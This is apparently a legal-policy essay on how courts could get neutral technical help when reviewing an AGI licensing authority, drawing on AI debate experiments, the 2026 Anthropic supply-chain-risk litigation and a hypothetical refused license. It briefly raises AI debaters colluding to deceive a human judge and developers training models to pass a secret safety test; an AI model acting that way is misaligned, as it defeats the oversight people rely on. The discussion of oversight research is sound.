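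This is limited evidence, because the judges had to explain the terms in a telephone interview, and a person can recognize an untestable claim without being able to define falsifiability. They were also state judges, not the federal judges who review national agencies, and the survey is now 25 years old. It is more worrying that, although the judges could ask the interviewer for a definition, only 16 percent did so for falsifiability and only one of the 400 did for error rates. A judge who doesn't realize she has misunderstood something will not think to appoint an expert to explain it.

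Dillon also describes an experiment in which Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked state judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The quality of the psychologist's study design varied between judges, but it made no significant difference to their decisions. In other studies, mock jurors relied on credentials when testimony became very complex, as Brewer would have expected. The few studies of how judges weigh conflicting experts suggest that judges mostly perform about as well as jurors.

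More recent evidence suggests that judges do a little better. CSAFE (2025), a research center for forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programs at the National Judicial College. They tended to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lawyers or the general public, according to CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021). Judges with more training reported excluding more of the evidence they saw, either because training made them stricter or because stricter judges sought more of it. Judges also have a chance to learn about fingerprints and bite marks because these come up in court year after year, and few would get that much practice with AI evaluations.

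### Experiments with AI debaters

AI researchers also study this problem because people may soon have to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, much as Kantrowitz wanted scientists to do. Researchers have since tested the idea by comparing judges who hear two debaters with judges who hear a single advisor.

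Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, a single AI advisor argued for one answer while the judge questioned the advisor.

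| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One advisor | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive increased AI judges' accuracy, but making the single advisor more persuasive reduced it.

These results make debate look better than it should, for two reasons. The advisor had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out is true of several such experiments. A court-appointed expert may be mistaken, but she isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend. The judges also didn't have the story, so the debaters could help just by quoting the right passage. A judge reviewing an agency has the whole record and needs help understanding it.

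Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. An AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its own solution, right or wrong. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In some trials a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution, and why.

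Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, judges checked less when they heard from it. In one of those pairings, the judge had done its own analysis in 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the advocate, but in 31 percent when it also heard the critic. A busy human judge might also check less after hearing from a critic.

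Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. This is mildly encouraging for courts, because one written critique is much cheaper than a long hearing. But the answers to these problems could be checked mechanically, and the finding may not hold for less clear-cut disputes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people. The 507 participants, recruited online, answered questions about unfamiliar scientific subjects such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Each person chose between two statements, went through one of several procedures, and chose again.

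Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single advisor. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not far above a coin toss. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since in the debate and group-discussion conditions combined, people who afterward rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time.

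AI judges gained less consistently. When the researchers gave them no initial false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could have been chance. A human judge who asked an AI model to decide which expert had won an argument could not count on the argument to improve the model's answer.

These experiments were very different from a court case. Every question in them had one correct answer, which the researchers knew. A judge reviewing an AGI authority would ask whether its decision was reasonable, and nobody would have an answer key. The people in the 2026 study read about 600 words of argument, whereas a judge has months, law clerks and full briefs. She might do better than they did, but her questions would be harder. Expert witnesses, unlike AI debaters, have clients and reputations to protect.

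*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also raises the concern that advanced AI debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Human experts might do something similar without planning it. For example, two experts in AI evaluation on opposite sides of a lawsuit might both avoid mentioning a weakness in the tests their careers depend on.

Legal experiments don't always measure accuracy either. Sevier (2014) tested a redesigned science court, but the reported result is that litigants preferred it to the alternatives.

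### One expert, two opponents or a panel

A judge who relies on one neutral expert will be right about as often as the expert is. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time, the judge cannot tell which fifth of the answers are wrong. Judges seem to rely heavily on such experts, since the outcome nearly always matched the expert's view in the cases Cecil and Willging collected.

Two opposing experts give the judge objections to check. This works well when a non-expert can understand the mistake once somebody points it out, as with the Dublin laboratory's faulty measles test. An experiment that Dillon cites also found that jurors paid more attention to opposing experts than to a court-appointed one. But if the judge can't follow the objection, her choice between the experts is again no better than Brewer's coin toss. She also can't tell from the disagreement how divided the field is, because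 each side looked for an expert who supported it.

The judge could learn more by asking several experts separately. A panel adds less when its members make the same mistakes, and a simple calculation shows how quickly its value falls.

Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. If five experts make mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. Now suppose that in a fraction *c* of cases they all give the same answer because they rely on the same source, such as one flawed safety test, and that in the remaining cases they are independent. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then *c*, and the majority is right with probability 0.80*c* + 0.94(1 − *c*).

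| Correlation between errors (*c*) | Two experts agree: chance they are right | Majority of five is right | Majority of a very large panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second column assumes that the judge starts with no idea which answer is right. An expert is four times as likely to answer yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no (0.8 divided by 0.2). Two independent yeses are 16 times as likely, which gives a 94 percent chance that yes is right. If the second expert merely copies the first, as in the guru's case, the ratio stays at four and the chance at 80 percent.

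At a correlation of 0.5, five experts do slightly worse than three independent ones, who would be right 90 percent of the time. Adding hundreds more would only let the panel match those three. The pattern is similar when experts estimate a number, such as the probability that a model will evade its safeguards. If their estimates are equally reliable and have a correlation of *c*, the average of *n* of them is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are as precise as about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, can be more precise than two.

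Nobody knows how correlated frontier AI evaluators' errors are, but the correlation could easily be high because many evaluators have worked at the same companies and used the same tests. A statistician or computer security specialist from outside the field might be less accurate than another insider but still add more to a panel.

The study by Carro and colleagues gives some support to choosing varied people and not requiring them to agree. They also set up panels of AI judges, some starting with a correct belief and some with a false one. When all three judges on a panel were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer in 26 percent of cases and corrected a wrong one in only 18 percent. On panels of different models, they abandoned a right answer in 19 percent of cases and corrected a wrong one in 26 percent. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made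 no significant difference. Among the human participants, group discussion after a debate did not improve the results, but combining people's separate answers, weighted by confidence, produced the best result in the study, 65 percent. These panels were made up of judges, not experts, but experts who confer may influence each other in the same way.

A judge reviewing an agency only has to decide whether its choice was reasonable, so the split among experts might matter more to her than the majority's answer. If two of five experts, asked separately, would have accepted the agency's safety test, that is probably enough to show that a competent person could choose it. Experts with the same training could still mislead her, because all five might reject a sound method that none of them had used.

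## Applying the devices to an AGI authority

In 2026 the US government took on some of the work an AGI authority would do. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic." Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reports that the company had to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used export controls and the models returned on July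 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. It said publicly that it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

The administration reportedly finished a framework for such reviews in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A court would find it hard to enforce an unpublished framework. In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court could compare the FDA's refusals with the agency's earlier guidance, but a judge can't make a similar comparison if nobody outside the government has seen the guidance.

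Just Security argued, probably correctly, that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system with no basis in a statute. Export orders, however, usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which prevents companies from using the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge most export decisions. If the June order rested on it too, a judge could have considered whether the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but not whether its technical reasoning was arbitrary.

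### The Anthropic lawsuits

Judges had to assess technical claims about an AI model in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California trial court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, where Congress requires all challenges under the second statute to be filed.

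The main technical question was what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivering it. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors." The memorandum did not explain how any of this would work.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the company's answer. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's own systems. The company can update Claude only by supplying a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this, and its argument changed. In his first sworn statement, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. In his second, a week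 later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found the designation arbitrary and capricious, and held that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it. Her background information on the technology came from a statement by an Anthropic executive, not from a neutral expert. The record rule would normally have excluded the statement, but she considered it because the administrative record was "entirely silent" on the subject. She cited the Ninth Circuit's salmon decision, which had reversed Judge Wanger for admitting too much outside evidence. She added that she would have reached the same result without the statement, and that the government had relied on parts of it too.

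Judge Wald once had to work through several thousand pages about power plants. Lin, by contrast, had too little to review. The government's entire rationale fit in four pages, and a neutral expert would have found little in them to explain.

The other case is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April, three judges refused to suspend the designation but expedited the case. They ordered both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the argument in May, they pressed both lawyers on whether the "black box" nature of AI justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Anthropic said it could not control its models in classified settings, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation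 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no neutral expert appointed through late August.

The judges did get help from outside groups, which Chief Justice Roberts had said in *Loper Bright* would educate courts on technical subjects. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government. So the court could draw on the engineers who knew the technology best, but only as supporters of one side.

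In September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for it, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work. A neutral expert could have told both courts how much they could infer about the national security version from refusals by the commercial one.

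The answer would probably not have changed either result, because the statutes are worded differently. The statute before Lin covers sabotage by an "adversary," while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read this to include restrictions a company imposes openly and with no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors." The majority also gave the department extra deference because the subject was national security.

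Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, had argued the month before that courts must separate genuine national security judgments from pretexts. A machine learning expert can't help much with that, since it depends on whether officials believed their own explanation. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing.

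### Who could be neutral

A judge who wanted a neutral expert on frontier AI would find that most people who know the newest models work for the companies that build them or need those companies' permission to test them.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it can still redact confidential information and ask for delays.

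These evaluators probably know more about unreleased models than anyone else outside the two companies, but they would make awkward neutral experts. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either sued an AGI authority, METR would be advising the judge about a company whose cooperation it needs for its work. An evaluator who knew only a competitor's models would depend less on the company that sued but would also know less about its technology.

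The redaction rights could also conflict with an expert's duties to the parties under Rule 706. A judge would have to ask candidates which agreements bind them and get the company to waive those agreements where necessary. The authority's own evaluators and contractors would be no more neutral than the company's, and academics may hope to work for either side.

Commitment to a point of view can also bias an expert. Schachtman, in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*, argues that these "positional conflicts" can be more powerful than conflicts created by profit. The recruiters for the breast implant panel tried to avoid both kinds. In AI, a researcher who has spent years warning about human extinction, or one who has campaigned against regulation, might have no payments to disclose.

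### The dispute over the judges' science manual

Judges can also turn to neutral reading material. The best known is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies have produced for more than 30 years. The center released the fourth edition on December 31, 2025, and it was the first to include a chapter on climate science. *FJC*, an article about the dispute that followed, describes a chapter of more than 90 pages that defined terms, summarized the scientific consensus and explained how researchers link particular weather events to global warming. The chapter acknowledged uncertainty in some areas.

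Twenty-seven state attorneys general demanded on January 29, 2026, that the center withdraw the chapter. Twenty-two of them also urged Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut off its funding, according to Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*. Eight days after the demand, Judge Robin Rosenberg, the center's director, replied in one sentence that the center "has omitted" the chapter, as Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reported. The center kept the rest of the manual.

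The reply was so short that readers have to infer the center's reasons. Critics mainly complained that the chapter put "a thumb on one side of the scale" while related cases were before the courts (quoted in Green Building Law Update, 2026).

The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their website, but they too took it down after criticism from President Trump and other Republicans, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual*. They said they were reviewing how they had produced the chapter and that the review was "not about the validity of climate science," Eos reported. In *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions*, the AGU, an association of earth scientists, called for the chapter's return and said that *Loper Bright* had made the need more urgent.

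The critics had a point about timing, because methods for tracing a flood or heat wave to global warming matter a great deal in lawsuits against oil companies. But almost any useful guide to a disputed science will help one side in some pending case. This problem would be extreme for a guide to AI evaluations, because a handful of companies would be involved in most of the cases. A permanent scientific office like Trubatch's might be even more vulnerable than the manual, since it would advise on individual cases and depend on Congress for its budget.

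### A refused license

Suppose Congress has created an AGI authority, and a developer applies for a license to train a new model. The authority has a secret test of 200 tasks that measures how much a model could help someone make a pathogen. It refuses a license if it predicts that the new model will score above 60 percent. Since the new model doesn't exist yet, the authority tests three of the developer's smaller models and extrapolates.

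| Computing power used in training (smallest model = 1) | Score on the secret test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 (the proposed model) | Predicted: 61% with an S-shaped curve, 53% with a straight line |

The authority uses the S-shaped curve and refuses the license. The developer, which knows the three scores, prefers the straight line and sues. It also suspects that the graders gave credit for answers that would fail in a laboratory, but it can't check because the tasks and answers are classified. One of the authority's statisticians had written in an internal memo that three models were too few for any prediction, but the authority left the memo out of the administrative record.

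If Congress let the case begin in a trial court, the judge could appoint a Rule 706 expert, such as a statistician to explain how the two curves differ. The statistician could calculate both predictions using only numbers in the record. He could also show that, if the 200 tasks are a random sample of possible ones, the largest model's 40 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a predicted 61 percent is practically indistinguishable from 60.

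This advice would matter less than the developer hoped. If the authority never explained why it chose the S-shaped curve, the judge could send the decision back without deciding which curve is better. If it explained that scores can't exceed 100 percent and that it preferred caution, she would probably have to uphold the refusal. After the Ninth Circuit's smelt and salmon rulings, the statistician's own preference for a straight line should not count.

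The judge would need a biologist with a security clearance to check the grading. Rule 706 would work badly here because the government's lawyers could cross-examine the biologist about everything, while the developer's lawyers could not ask about answers they were not allowed to read.

A technical advisor could start sooner. Both trial and appeals judges have some power to use one, although the D.C. Circuit dropped its plan for a computing tutorial in 2000. With a clearance, an advisor could read the whole sealed record. A judge who knew no biology would have little to rely on besides what the advisor said. The developer, already unable to see the test, could not see what the judge had learned about it either.

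The Seventh Circuit's decision in the Illinois mental health case is a serious obstacle because it disqualified a judge who had received private briefings on disputed facts. Here, the parties dispute whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. The judge would be safer if she limited the advisor to statistics and gave both sides the advisor's explanation in writing, which need not reveal any secrets. Scientific staff of the kind Kumar wants appeals courts to hire could also do the advisor's job.

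A special master would be the best person to examine the secret material, as long as her task was narrow. Like Kenneth Bass with the hostage rescue files, she could read the 600 classified answers, compare the grades with the authority's written instructions and prepare a public summary. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 48 allows even an appeals court to appoint a master for "ancillary" matters, which might include sorting and summarizing a secret file but probably not the central dispute.

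If the master found that graders had broken their own rules in 30 of the 600 cases, the judge could reasonably send the decision back. She could not ask the master whether the refusal was lawful, because of the *La Buy* and Microsoft decisions. The government would also cite *Egan* to argue that the master should not see the tasks. The statistician's memo would not be in the record, and after *Cobell* the judge could hardly send the master to search the authority's offices for it.

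A technical committee would have nothing to enforce at this stage, since no court has found that the authority broke the law.

No judge could refer the dispute to a science court either, but the authority could hold a similar proceeding before it decided. The two sides would probably agree on the three scores and argue about the curve and the grading. Neutral scientists might well report that three results can't show which curve is right. Their report would be in the administrative record, so a judge could use it later. The authority could still overrule the scientists, as the FDA commissioner did with the aspartame board, but it would have to explain why. The part of the hearing about grading would have to be secret, although Kantrowitz wanted the whole process to be public.

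### Time

Past panels and appointees worked much more slowly than AI companies now release models.

| Proceeding | Time taken |
|---|---|
| National breast implant panel | More than two years from the first appointment to the report |
| Oregon breast implant advisors | About four months in all |
| Smelt experts | About a year from appointment to ruling |
| Bass's review of the hostage rescue files | 23 months from appointment to report |
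| Aspartame board | Eight months from hearing to ruling, after a wait of more than five years |
| Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit | Six and a half months from filing to ruling, with no neutral expert and a fast schedule |

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic announced its Mythos model and released Fable 5 while the D.C. Circuit was considering its case. The Commerce Department's June action kept two models off the market for only 19 days.

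The comparison is a little unfair to the courts, because a dispute about a testing method can outlast the model it began with. A ruling after eight months is still useful if the authority plans to use the same S-shaped curve for the developer's next application. Federal judges can sometimes decide such a case after the original dispute has ended, when the problem is likely to recur but always ends too soon for a full hearing.

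The delay hurts one side or the other. The D.C. Circuit left Anthropic's designation in force while it considered the case, and the developer in the example would probably have to wait too. If the authority had granted the license and opponents had sued, delay would help the developer, which could finish training the model before the court ruled.

A narrow task would save a lot of time. A biologist who checked 30 answers a day could finish all 600 in four working weeks if she already had a clearance. Most of the long proceedings in the table spent months on recruiting, arguments about procedure or enormous files. A standing list like the surveillance court's would avoid the recruiting delay.

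### What Congress could write into the statute

Courts may have to handle such cases before Congress gives them any special tools. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that a federal chief judge at a bar association event in California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave it to the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this." If Congress did create an AGI authority, it could remove several of the obstacles in the licensing example, though each change would have a drawback.

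One term could create such a list of experts with clearances and set a penalty to keep the executive branch from shutting out likely critics. If the authority would not show its secret test to any expert on the list, it could not rely on the test in court. Criminal trials already work roughly like this. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can dismiss charges if the government refuses to disclose secret evidence that the defense needs.

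But a failed prosecution usually frees one defendant, whereas this penalty could let a company train a model that would help people make pathogens. Judges would be very reluctant to use it, and the authority would know that. Experts on a public list could also face the kind of political pressure that got the climate chapter removed. Keeping their names secret would protect them, but then nobody outside the court could check them for conflicts of interest.

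Another term could give the court's expert access to the developer's models and the authority's test. The expert could repeat the test to check the scores. She might also want to test a fourth model, trained with 300 times the computing power of the smallest, to find out which curve is better. The S-shaped curve predicts a score of 50 percent for that model, and the straight line predicts 45. With only 200 tasks, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the new test would probably not show which curve is better.

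The legal objection, which the Ninth Circuit made in *Asarco*, is that new evidence leads judges to substitute their judgment for the agency's. The expert's access also creates a security risk, because a thief who broke into her computers might get both an advanced model and a guide to what a weapon maker needs to know. Congress could reduce both problems by letting the expert repeat the authority's tests only on the authority's secure computers. If she got different results, the judge would send the decision back to the authority instead of choosing between the two sets of scores.

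Congress could also require the court to publish its expert's advice, leaving out secrets. This would deal with much of the Seventh Circuit's objection to private briefings, and it would let other scientists find mistakes. A report on curve-fitting would be easy to publish, but a report on the grading would have to include which steps the model got right, which the authority is trying to keep secret. Developers might learn how to get past the test even from the report on curve-fitting. Somebody would also have to control the redactions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their evaluators. In a lawsuit against the authority, the executive branch would want that power, although its own agency would be the defendant.

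The last term would be a right of reply. Both sides would receive the advice and have perhaps 14 days to answer it before the judge ruled. The Constitution may require less. In Anthropic's two cases, Lin held that the government should have heard the company before acting against it, while the D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a chance to respond. A developer that has never held a license would also have a weaker claim to a hearing than one whose license the authority had taken away.

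A right of reply would delay a simple case by only two weeks. But well-funded parties would probably ask for more time and file reports by their own experts, and the judge could end up holding the "mini-trial" that Ginsburg feared.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Congress could let a lawyer with a security clearance reply for the developer, as cleared lawyers have done for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. She could read the classified answers but could not discuss them with the developer's scientists, so she might be no better than the judge at telling whether an answer would work. If the statute let her consult the scientists, the developer could use what they learned to train its next model to pass the test. A biologist with a clearance and no other work for the developer could assist her, but the developer would have to compete with the court and the authority for the few people who qualify.
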